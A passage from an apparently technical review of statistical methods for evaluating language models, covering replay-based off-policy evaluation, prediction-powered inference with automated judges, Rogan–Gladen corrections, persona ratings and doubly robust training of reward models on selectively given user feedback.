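Jin and Syrgkanis combine the log with two other sources. One is a small experiment that assigns models at random, which shows how ordinary users rate a given text. The other is *replay*, which means running each model on stored prompts to find out what it would have written. They prove that these two sources are enough to determine each model's value:

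$$V(a)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\text{replay}(x,a)}\bigl[r^*(x,m)\bigr]$$

Here $a$ is the model, $m$ is a text it writes for context $x$, and $r^*(x,m)$ is the average rating of that text in the experiment. The comparison is valid without the large log, but the log can make the estimates more precise.

The proof needs five assumptions. Assignment in the experiment must be random. Replay must generate texts the way the deployed model would have, and every text it generates must have been possible in the experiment. The same text must get the same ratings from the same kind of user in every source. The user's unrecorded traits must not affect the text once the context and the model are fixed, which rules out long conversations where the user's later messages steer the model. The experiment's contexts must represent the population of interest.

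The doubly robust version averages predicted ratings over the replayed texts, then corrects them with the experiment's ratings:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(a)=\hat V_{\text{direct}}(a)+\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{j=1}^{n_e}\frac{\mathbf{1}(a_j=a)}{p(a)}\bigl(y_j-\hat r(x_j,m_j)\bigr)$$

where $n_e$ is the number of cases in the experiment, $p(a)$ is the probability of assigning model $a$, and $\hat r$ is a rating model fitted to other cases. The weight is simply $1/p(a)$, however long the response is, because the experiment randomized the choice of model and not the individual tokens. The evaluator knows $p(a)$ exactly, so standard theory guarantees that the correction removes the rating model's bias. It can't fix a faulty replay. If a provider has updated the model since the experiment, the replayed texts and the corrected ones come from different policies.

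Jin and Syrgkanis tested this on summaries that 20 models wrote of 48 news articles. They simulated the logs and experiments by drawing from a fixed set of scored summaries. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated model values, averaged over experiments with 100, 200 and 800 ratings.

| How the rating model was fitted | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| On the log only | 0.048 | 0.039 |
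| On the log and the experiment together | 0.048 | 0.054 |
| On the experiment, with features learned from the log | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| On the experiment only | 0.084 | 0.161 |

The correction helped only when the rating model was built entirely from the biased log. Otherwise it mostly added noise. An experiment with 100 ratings of 20 models has about five ratings per model, each with a weight of 20.

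The log was most useful when the experiment was tiny. Jin and Syrgkanis also measured *regret*, the quality lost by recommending a model other than the best one for each article. With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 experimental ratings, using the log cut average regret from 0.0170 to 0.0128. With 200 experimental ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121.

### Simulated runs for agents

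An agent that browses websites or carries out tasks over many steps is harder to evaluate, because replay covers only the agent's side of the interaction. The evaluator can have the agent produce its next command, but can't know which page the website would have shown without running that command, which may be expensive or have irreversible effects. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, train a simulator on logged runs of other agents to supply the missing replies.

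The simulator is a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a plausible output remains. It generates the next observation as a list of numbers, which an adapter turns into input for the agent's language model. The agent then chooses an action, and the process repeats until the run ends. A separate component predicts the rewards, and the estimate is the average total reward over many simulated runs. The researchers train their own encoder because two observations that differ by a single "not" can be close together in an ordinary embedding but lead to very different results. This problem could also violate the smoothness assumption in *OTROPE*.

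The method also steers the simulation towards observations after which the agent's later actions would be more probable. This is a questionable step. In a real environment, the next page depends on what has happened so far, not on what the agent is likely to do afterwards. Steering did help with ranking, however. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, removing it lowered the rank correlation with the true values from 0.90 to 0.30 in a single run. (A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.)

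Liu and colleagues tested the simulator on four benchmarks. To get policies of different quality, they took trained agents and replaced 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of their actions with random ones. They then checked whether each method ranked the versions correctly. The weights for whole runs spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Across six configurations, the simulator's rank correlation ranged from 0.67 to 0.90, with an average of 0.82. The average was −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator, −0.61 for IPW and 0.48 for normalised IPW, even though these methods were given the logging model's token probabilities. Some of normalised IPW's success was accidental, because weights too small for the computer to represent had created ties.

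Five of the six configurations ranked only five versions of one agent, so the results are uncertain. In one of these configurations, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the simulator's correlation ran from −0.91 to 1.00. Telling a good agent from one that acts at random is also easier than choosing between two good agents, and a correct ranking doesn't show that the estimated values are accurate.

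This approach is a direct method that uses a simulator as its outcome model. It is not doubly robust because it has no term to correct the simulator's errors. Liu and colleagues prove that the steered simulation can be broken into single steps, but they do not bound the error of the final estimate, and they acknowledge that errors can build up from step to step. They suggest ranking the agents with the simulator first, then doing a small number of real runs on those that rank highest or are hardest to tell apart.

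## Correcting an automated judge with human labels

An evaluator who can collect a few hundred human labels on the new model's outputs doesn't need to reweight an older model's labels. If the evaluator picks those outputs at random, every label has the same known weight, and an automated judge can predict the labels for the rest.

### Prediction-powered inference

Suppose a judge marks 10,000 outputs as pass or fail and passes 80 per cent of them. The evaluator draws another 500 outputs at random and has both the judge and human reviewers mark them. On these 500, the humans' pass rate is 8 points below the judge's. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which dates from 2023, adds this average difference to the judge's pass rate, so the estimate is 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72. In symbols,

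$$\hat V_{\text{PPI}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat m(\tilde x_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-\hat m(x_i)\bigr)$$

where $\tilde x_j$ is one of the $N$ unlabelled outputs, $x_i$ is one of the $n$ labelled ones, $\hat m$ is the judge's score and $y_i$ is the human label.

This is the doubly robust formula with the judge as its outcome model. Each of the 10,500 outputs had a 1 in 21 chance of getting a human label, so each of the 500 errors has a weight of 21. Adding up the weighted errors and dividing by 10,500 gives the plain average of the 500 errors. Augmented IPW differs slightly from PPI because it averages the judge's scores over all 10,500 outputs, while PPI averages them over only the 10,000 unlabelled ones (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023, *PPI++*).

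The evaluator set the labelling probability, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Cross-fitting is unnecessary because nobody trained the judge on these labels. But an evaluator who rewrites the judge's instructions until its verdicts match the 500 labels has in effect trained the judge on them, and needs new labels for the correction.

The two samples are independent, so their variances add. If the differences between human and judge have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is

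$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.4^2}{500}}\approx0.018$$

or 1.8 points. The 500 human labels alone would give $\sqrt{0.72\times0.28/500}$, or 2.0 points.

Ten thousand verdicts from the judge therefore reduce the standard error by only about 9 per cent, as much as another 100 human labels would have. About 95 per cent of the remaining variance comes from the 500 differences between the human labels and the judge's verdicts, so running the judge on a million more outputs would barely help. The gain depends on how much less these differences vary than the human labels, and here the variances are 0.16 for the differences and 0.20 for the labels.

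The usual measure, agreement with human labels, makes a judge like this look more useful than it is. Among the 500 labelled outputs, it passes about 62 that the humans fail and fails about 22 that the humans pass, so it agrees with them 83 per cent of the time. Passing every output would produce 72 per cent agreement but give the evaluator no information. To halve the standard error, the judge would have to disagree with the humans on fewer than 5 per cent of outputs.

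### Power tuning

Plain PPI can also make matters worse. If the judge tossed a coin for each output, the estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be 3.0 points. The evaluator would have done better to ignore the judge. *Power tuning*, which Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic added in *PPI++*, prevents this by giving the judge an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat V_\lambda=\bar y+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat m(\tilde x_j)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat m(x_i)\right)$$

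where $\bar y$ is the average human label. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives plain PPI, and $\lambda=0$ ignores the judge. The bracket compares the judge's average on the unlabelled outputs with its average on the labelled ones. Both samples come from the same population, so the bracket averages zero over repeated draws, and any fixed $\lambda$ leaves the estimate unbiased.

Suppose the 500 labelled outputs happen to be slightly harder than average, so the judge passes 78 per cent of them and the humans pass 70 per cent. Plain PPI adds back the full 2 points and gives 72 per cent. In this example, though, a 1-point change in the judge's pass rate goes with a change of only about 0.6 points in the humans' pass rate. The most precise estimate therefore adds back 1.2 points and comes to 71.2 per cent. In general, the best value is

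$$\lambda^*=\frac{N}{N+n}\times\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,\hat m)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat m)}$$

which is 0.6 here and zero for the coin-tossing judge. With $\lambda=0.6$ the standard error falls to 1.7 points.

*Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) gives a formula for how much the judge's scores reduce the variance. The variance with the best $\lambda$, divided by the variance from human labels alone, is $1-(1-\pi_L)\rho^2$, where $\pi_L$ is the share of outputs with a human label and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.56 and the ratio is 0.70.

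Real judges often have lower correlations than that. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's verdicts with human preferences in about 55,000 chatbot comparisons and found 68 per cent agreement. This agreement rate would correspond to a correlation of about 0.37 if each side won half the time and the errors were symmetrical. At that correlation, even unlimited verdicts would reduce the variance by only 13 per cent.

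Evaluators have to estimate $\lambda$ from the labelled sample. Doing so adds little error when there are hundreds of labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that in large samples the tuned estimate is at least as precise as both plain PPI and the human labels alone. With a few dozen labels, the estimate of $\lambda$ is noisy.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction and its rivals

An older method comes from medical screening. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses the judge's *sensitivity* $q_1$, the share of good outputs that it passes, and its *specificity* $q_0$, the share of bad outputs that it fails. In the example these are 0.94 and 0.56. The judge's pass rate $p$ combines the good outputs that it rightly passes with the bad ones that it wrongly passes:

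$$p=Vq_1+(1-V)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for the true pass rate $V$ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*:

$$V=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}=\frac{0.80+0.56-1}{0.50}=0.72$$

The denominator is *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. If the labelled outputs are a random sample from the same model, the correction is algebraically the same as the tuned formula with $\lambda=1/J$, which is far from the best value when the judge is mediocre.

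| Method | $\lambda$ | Standard error (points) | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 2.0 | 500 |
| PPI with power tuning | 0.6 | 1.7 | 714 |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 1.8 | 600 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2 | 3.1 | 214 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this ranking of the three corrections holds generally for pass-or-fail labels. They also study two other methods. One replaces each verdict with the humans' pass rate among labelled outputs that got the same verdict (0.846 for a pass and 0.216 for a fail in the example), then applies the doubly robust formula. The other fits the pass rate, sensitivity and specificity together by maximum likelihood. These two methods and PPI with the best $\lambda$ have the same large-sample variance, which equals the efficiency bound. Plain PPI and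 Rogan–Gladen reach that bound only if the judge is perfect.

The choice of correction matters more when the judge gives ratings on a scale, because power tuning can only multiply them all by the same factor. If the step from 4 to 5 means much more to humans than the step from 1 to 2, a flexible curve that maps judge ratings to human ratings uses the information better. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of this case, all the corrections gave intervals with the right coverage, but the flexible ones gave the narrowest.

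They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. Each pair of models had between 414 and 494 votes, and the methods used a random tenth of them. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90 per cent intervals had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30 for the three efficient methods, 0.35 to 0.44 for plain PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. The judges' raw verdicts did far worse, and in several cases their intervals never contained the true win rate. The comparison doesn't include an estimate from the human labels alone. With 41 to 49 votes and a win rate near one half, the textbook formula gives that estimate an interval width of about 0.24 to 0.26, so the judges don't appear to have helped with so few labels.

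### Reusing labels for another model

Whatever its variance, Rogan–Gladen has the advantage of staying valid when the labelled outputs and the new ones have different pass rates, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Suppose the evaluator applies the 500 old labels to a better model with a true pass rate of 90 per cent. The judge would pass 89 per cent of its outputs. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.89 + 0.56 − 1)/0.50 = 0.90, which is correct, while plain PPI subtracts the 8 points estimated from the old labels and gives 0.81.

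The stability of the judge's error rates is a strong assumption, because a better model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on MMLU-Pro benchmark questions, comparing two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

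| Method | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI with power tuning, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

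In biology, sharing the error rates made the better model look 33 points worse. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, and dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch between the two. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them as a warning sign. This check would have clearly revealed the problem in biology. In math, however, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a confident estimate of a gap between two nearly equal models. Checking J also requires human labels for every model, which cancels much of the labeling saved by sharing error rates.

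In biology, power tuning with separate labels got the sign of the difference right but overstated its size, and its interval did not contain the true difference. The method is nearly unbiased when labelling is random, so an unlucky split of the questions into labelled and unlabelled sets could explain the error.

### How many human reviews are enough

The same variance formulas can tell an evaluator in advance how many labels to buy. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from $n^*$, the number of human reviews that a study would need without a judge. If the judge scores $M$ outputs in total and its ratings explain a share $R^2$ of the variance in human ratings, rearranging Kim's formula gives the number of human reviews needed for the same precision:

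$$n=\frac{M(1-R^2)}{M/n^*-R^2}$$

With $n^*=200$, $R^2=0.7$ and 2,000 judged outputs, 65 human reviews are enough. As the number of judged outputs grows, the requirement falls towards a lower limit of $n^*(1-R^2)$, which is 60 here. For the pass-or-fail judge in the running example, $R^2$ is 0.315, so an evaluator who accepts a standard error of 2.0 points could use about 350 human labels instead of 500.

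Kim's example assumes an unusually good judge, since an $R^2$ of 0.7 means a correlation of 0.84. With an $R^2$ of 0.1 and $n^*=100$, doubling the judged outputs from 200 to 400 reduces the number of reviews required only from 95 to 92. Estimates of $R^2$ usually come from a small pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates $R^2$, the main study will have too few human labels to reach its intended precision. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

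Evaluators can save a little more human review by having humans check more of the outputs on which the judge is less reliable. Kim gives an example with 500 outputs of a type where $R^2$ is 0.8, 500 of a type where it is 0.3, and $n^*=200$. The plan that needs the fewest reviews has humans check 33 of the first type and 61 of the second. That makes 94 reviews, compared with about 101 if every output has the same chance of review. The saving reached 12.9 per cent in the most favourable case Kim examined, but was barely 2 per cent when the judge's reliability differed less between types. When the chances of review are unequal, the evaluator must divide each error by its own labelling probability, as in the general doubly robust formula.

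The evaluator must also fix these probabilities without looking at the labels. Some platforms instead choose the next comparison based on earlier votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of PPI in AI evaluation assume this doesn't happen, although newer versions allow for it.

### When the raters are not a random sample

The evaluator often doesn't control who rates what. Crowdworkers tend to be younger and more educated than the general population, and some of them skip disturbing material. If younger people find a chatbot's answers safer than older people do, the average rating will be too high for a service with older users. PPI can't remove this bias, because its correction term is computed from the same skewed ratings.

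Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, return to the full doubly robust formula with estimated weights. They have ratings from a *source* group of raters and outputs, and want the average rating for a *target* group that has no ratings. For each rater and output in both groups, they prompt a language model to answer as a person of that gender, race, age and education would. The answer is a *persona rating*. The estimator is

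$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\hat m(w_i,\hat y_i)+\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s}c_j\,\hat\beta(w_j)\bigl(y_j-\hat m(w_j,\hat y_j)\bigr)$$

where the first sum runs over the $N_t$ target cases and the second over the $N_s$ source cases. Here $w$ describes the rater and the output, $\hat y$ is the persona rating, and $c_j$ is 1 if the rater completed the rating and 0 otherwise. The outcome model $\hat m$ predicts the human rating and uses the persona rating as one of its inputs, so it can learn to correct a persona that is consistently too generous.

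The weight $\hat\beta$ corrects for both dropout and the mix of raters and outputs. Suppose people without a college degree make up 35.3 per cent of the source raters and 62 per cent of the target population, and 80 per cent of the source raters without a degree complete their ratings. Each completed rating from this group then gets a weight of 0.62/(0.353 × 0.8), or about 2.2.

With text, no such table of shares exists. The usual approach estimates the ratio of target to source frequencies with one model and the completion probability with another, then divides, which can magnify the errors of both. Guerdan and colleagues instead train a neural network to output the weight directly, by minimising the *Riesz loss*:

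$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\bigl[c\,\beta(w)^2\bigr]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\bigl[\beta(w)\bigr]$$

For a single group that supplies a share $s$ of completed source ratings and a share $t$ of the target, the loss is $s\beta^2-2t\beta$. This is smallest at $\beta=t/s$, the correct weight. The evaluator can compute the loss without knowing the true weights. Both the network and the outcome model use five-fold cross-fitting.

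The method needs overlap and no hidden confounding, so the recorded traits must account for who drops out. It also assumes that people with the same recorded traits would give the same output the same average rating in both groups. The theorem behind the confidence interval requires both models to approach the truth, as well as the usual condition on the product of their errors. It therefore doesn't cover cases where one model is misspecified, even if the other is right.

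### Tests of the persona method

The researchers tested the estimator on three datasets, varying the quality of the persona ratings, the difference between source and target, and the dropout rate. The first dataset was fully synthetic. The second used 1,000 real conversations from PRISM, a collection of chats with language models, but GPT-5 supplied the "human" helpfulness ratings. The third, DICES, had real safety ratings from 25 people for each of 300 conversations, with simulated dropout. In DICES, each source conversation contained one type of harm, while each target conversation contained several. The table shows how often 95 per cent intervals contained the true average, across all conditions.

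| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the source ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPI with power tuning | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| PPI with a flexible calibration model | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, two separate weight models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, Riesz loss | 100% | 93% | 86% |

On DICES, the only dataset with real human ratings, even the best method had coverage below 95 per cent. On both DICES and PRISM, coverage reached the intended level only when the persona ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the human ones, and it fell when source and target differed too much. The two doubly robust versions use the same formula, yet on DICES the intervals from one contained the true value 86 per cent of the time and those from the other 32 per cent. How well an estimator learns the weights evidently matters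 more here than whether it is doubly robust in theory.

Two features of the tests probably make the method look better than it is. In the main experiments, the researchers made persona ratings by adding noise to the actual human ratings, so these contained information about individual raters that no demographic prompt could supply. Personas from real language models had lower correlations on DICES (0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini), although several gave coverage similar to that of artificial personas with a correlation of 0.6. The researchers also say they chose a smaller neural network partly because it improved coverage, which an evaluator can't measure without knowing the true average.

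### Choosing between individual outputs

A corrected average can be accurate even if the judge's scores don't help in choosing between two responses. In the running example, subtracting 8 points from every score corrects the average but leaves the order of the responses unchanged. This matters for *best-of-N selection*, in which a system generates several responses to a prompt and shows the user the one with the highest judge score.

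*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four responses each. GPT-5 was the judge, and a reference score stored with each response represented its true quality. The correlation between the two scores was 0.47 over all responses. But the judge's choices achieved only 21 per cent of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. The judge picked the best response 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

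The overall correlation is misleading because differences between prompts account for 81 per cent of the variance in the reference scores. Some prompts get poor responses from every model, which lowers both the judge's scores and the reference scores. A judge that gave all four responses their prompt's average reference score would have an overall correlation of 0.9 but would be useless for choosing among them. Within prompts, GPT-5's correlation was 0.27. It used only about 20 distinct scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time.

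Landesberg recalibrated the scores of five other judges with a curve that never reverses their order. This raised the overall correlation by about 23 per cent on average but left the quality of the choices essentially unchanged. Asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly worked better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60 to 4 per cent, and the judge achieved 61 per cent of the possible improvement, up from 21 per cent, though 500 deliberately easy pairs inflated both percentages of improvement. In a stricter test with a fixed budget, the judge did worse when it compared all four responses with one another than when it scored them separately.

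Judges also differ widely. On 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and achieved 69 per cent of the possible improvement, while Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.23 and achieved 19 per cent. The reference scores are only proxies for quality, so the exact figures may not carry over to human preferences.

Having the judge pick the best of four responses is itself a policy, and an evaluator can estimate its value with PPI. The human labels must then come from a random sample of the responses the judge picked. Labels on responses drawn from all four would give the wrong correction, because the judge picks the response with the highest score, which is more likely than the others to be overrated.

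## Training reward models on selective feedback

Most feedback on a deployed chatbot comes from users who choose to press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Developers use this feedback for training as well as evaluation. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they fit a *reward model*, an outcome model that predicts how much users will like a response, and then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher predicted ratings. If the reward model has learned the tastes of the people who leave ratings, the chatbot will be trained to please them rather than users in general.

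Replacing the users with an automated judge would avoid this bias but lose information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared revised responses that a model wrote with and without user feedback. The revisions that used feedback fixed the targeted problems significantly more often. But when a model could fix a problem only because of the feedback, language model judges frequently preferred the response that still had the problem.

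### What a reward model learns from volunteers

Suppose a service randomly picks a brief or detailed style for each answer. Eighty per cent of its users are casual users, who rate 5 per cent of the answers they receive. The other 20 per cent are experts, who rate 40 per cent of theirs. For 1,000 answers in each style, a log that matched these probabilities exactly would look like this.

| Style | Casual users satisfied | Experts satisfied | All users satisfied | Positive ratings, casual users | Positive ratings, experts | Positive ratings, all |
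|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 80% | 40% | 72% | 32 of 40 | 32 of 80 | 64 of 120 (53%) |
| Detailed | 60% | 90% | 66% | 24 of 40 | 72 of 80 | 96 of 120 (80%) |

A reward model usually takes the prompt and the response as input, but no information about the user. If it were fitted to these ratings, it would score brief answers at 0.53 and detailed ones at 0.80, and training would push the chatbot towards the style that fewer users like.

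The bias arises because the type of user affects who rates but is not an input to the reward model. If the model's inputs included everything that influenced the decision to rate, and the model was flexible enough to use them, ordinary fitting would give the right predictions with enough data, because rated cases would be typical of all cases with the same inputs. A reward model that lacks some of these inputs, or is too simple, fits best where there are the most ratings, as the outcome model that ignored difficulty did.

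### The doubly robust loss

Training means choosing the reward model's adjustable numbers, written $\theta$, to minimise its average *loss*, a measure of how far its scores are from the ratings. The developer wants the average loss over all cases but can compute it only for the rated ones. This is again an average with missing outcomes, so the doubly robust formula applies, with the loss in place of the rating:

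$$\hat L_{\text{DR}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{r_i}{\hat\pi_0(x_i)}\bigl(\ell_i(\theta)-\hat\ell_i(\theta)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the actual loss on case $i$, $\hat\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss a second model predicts for it, $r_i$ is 1 if the user rated the response and 0 otherwise, and $\hat\pi_0(x_i)$ is the estimated probability of a rating. The context $x_i$ can include facts about the user that are not inputs to the reward model. We are now estimating the reward model, and the nuisance models are the loss predictor and the propensity model.

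The derivation for a mean also applies here, with losses in place of outcomes. Suppose that whether a case is rated depends only on its recorded context. Then the predicted loss cancels on average if the propensities are correct, and the correction averages zero if the predicted loss is correct. Either way, each case contributes on average the true loss for its context, which the developer wanted to minimise.

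The estimated loss has to be right for many values of $\theta$, though, because training compares candidate reward models. Correct propensities are enough for every candidate, but a loss predictor has to be correct for each one, and its target changes whenever the reward model does. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) shows that for common regression, classification and text generation losses, the second model can more simply predict the rating itself, and the predicted loss for any candidate can be calculated from that rating.

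In the example, the loss is the squared difference between the score and the rating, where a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. The propensities are correct, but the second model ignores the type of user and predicts a 53 per cent chance of a thumbs-up for every brief answer. The calculation below is for a candidate that scores brief answers at 0.72.

| | Rated | Average actual loss | Predicted loss | Weight | Contribution to the correction |
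|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 40 | 0.166 | 0.284 | 20 | −0.094 |
| Experts | 80 | 0.342 | 0.284 | 2.5 | +0.012 |

The estimated loss is 0.284 − 0.094 + 0.012 = 0.202, which is the true average over all 1,000 users. The same calculation gives 0.236 for a candidate that scores brief answers at 0.53, so training selects 0.72, the correct score. If the loss is averaged over the raters alone, it is 0.284 for the score of 0.72 and 0.249 for 0.53, so training would select 0.53 instead.

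The developer could instead make the opposite mistake, predicting satisfaction correctly for each type of user but assuming that everyone rates 12 per cent of the time. The actual and predicted losses then agree within each group, so the correction is zero and the best score is still 0.72. If both models ignore the type of user, the best score is 0.53 again.

This kind of training can also be noisy. Minimising the squared loss is equivalent to fitting the reward model by least squares to a substitute rating for each case, which is the doubly robust contribution from the earlier sections. With the constant prediction of 0.53, the substitute is 0.53 for an unrated answer, 9.9 for a casual user's thumbs-up and −10.1 for a casual user's thumbs-down. These average to the right value, but changing one casual user's rating moves the score for brief answers by 0.02, and a flexible reward model may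 fit the extreme values instead of averaging them out.

### Recommender systems

Dudík and colleagues trained classifiers on doubly robust losses in 2011, as described earlier. Voluntary ratings received more attention in research on recommender systems, where people tend to rate films or products they chose because they expected to like them. In *Doubly Robust Joint Learning for Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined predicted errors with propensities to estimate how well a system predicts ratings, then trained the system on that estimate. Their method takes the propensities as given and alternates between updating the error predictor to match the current rating model and updating the rating model using the new predicted errors. They report that it outperformed the best existing methods on four real datasets.

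Later work found the method unstable. *StableDR* (Li, Zheng and Wu, 2022) points out that the method's bias and variance can grow without limit as the estimated propensities approach zero, and that recommenders have many rarely active users and obscure items with very small propensities. If the true propensity is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.001, the product bias for that case is nine times the loss predictor's error. The loss predictor is also likely to be least accurate on unrated items, because it learns only from rated ones.

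Their solution starts from normalised IPW, which stays within the range of the actual losses. To restore double robustness, they fit the propensities under the constraint that the weighted average of the *predicted* losses on rated cases equals the plain average of the predicted losses on all cases. In the example, the correct predicted losses are 0.166 for casual users and 0.342 for experts, and the average over everyone is 0.202. The weighted average over raters equals that figure only if casual users receive 80 per cent of the weight, which is their true share. If the propensities are already correct, the constraint holds almost automatically in a large log.

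Two datasets allow a direct test because they contain ratings of both randomly assigned items and items that users chose. In Coat, 290 users each rated 24 coats they chose and 16 random ones. Yahoo! R3 has about 312,000 ratings of songs that users chose to rate and 54,000 of random songs. Li and colleagues trained three kinds of rating model on the chosen items and tested them on the random ones. The table shows the mean squared error.

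| Dataset and rating model | No adjustment | IPW, normalised | Joint learning | Stabilised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat, matrix factorisation | 0.243 | 0.233 | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| Coat, sparse linear | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.241 | 0.236 |
| Coat, neural network | 0.205 | 0.190 | 0.212 | 0.190 |
| Yahoo! R3, matrix factorisation | 0.250 | 0.193 | 0.219 | 0.209 |
| Yahoo! R3, sparse linear | 0.213 | 0.216 | 0.204 | 0.208 |
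| Yahoo! R3, neural network | 0.322 | 0.169 | 0.245 | 0.166 |

Joint learning had a lower error than no adjustment in five of the six rows, but it beat normalised IPW in only three. The stabilised version beat joint learning in five rows. These figures come from researchers proposing a rival method, who reran joint learning themselves. Li and colleagues add the constraint to the training loss as a penalty, which had to be tuned. With a penalty of zero, their method did slightly worse than joint learning.

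*Enhanced Doubly Robust Learning for Debiasing Post-Click Conversion Rate Estimation* (2021) studies the same problem in predicting whether someone who clicks on an item goes on to buy it. It keeps the doubly robust formula but trains the loss predictor to reduce the variance of the estimated loss. In Li and colleagues' comparison, this version had a slightly lower error than joint learning in five of the six rows, by at most 0.009.

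### Preference optimisation as causal inference

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, applied double robustness to training language models. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, extend the idea to pairwise comparisons and cite Lin and colleagues' paper as the only earlier work of this kind. Lin and colleagues adjust the language model directly instead of training a reusable reward model, but the selection problem is the same. In their example, people who use hate speech are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a model trained on those ratings may learn that hateful text is good.

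Their data consist of single texts, each with a reader's numerical response. The method uses two sources. A large dataset, in which readers may have chosen what to read, trains an outcome model $\hat g$. A smaller experiment, in which readers were assigned texts at random, supplies the correction. The language model $f$ is then trained to maximise

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(f)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}u_j\,\hat g(\tilde x_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\bigl(y_i-\hat g(x_i)\bigr)$$

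The first sum is the predicted outcome of texts $\tilde x_j$ that a fixed model $f_0$ wrote. The weight $u_j$ is the text's probability under $f$ divided by its probability under $f_0$. It makes these texts represent $f$, which avoids generating new text after every change to $f$. The second sum corrects the predictions with the experiment's responses $y_i$. Its weight $w_i$ is the probability of text $x_i$ under $f$ divided by the experiment's probability of assigning it. Since the experimenters chose the assignment probabilities, a wrong outcome model does not bias the objective, provided the experiment could have assigned any text that $f$ might write. Lin and colleagues note that the first sum alone is closely related to ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

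They tested the method with Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, and had GPT-4 compare outputs on 2,000 prompts per dataset. On social media comments that crowdworkers had marked as hateful or not, the doubly robust version significantly outperformed training on the outcome model alone. On texts about the Hong Kong protests, where the outcome was how strongly readers supported US help for the protesters, weighting alone did better than the doubly robust version. Those responses were hard to predict, so the outcome model probably added noise.

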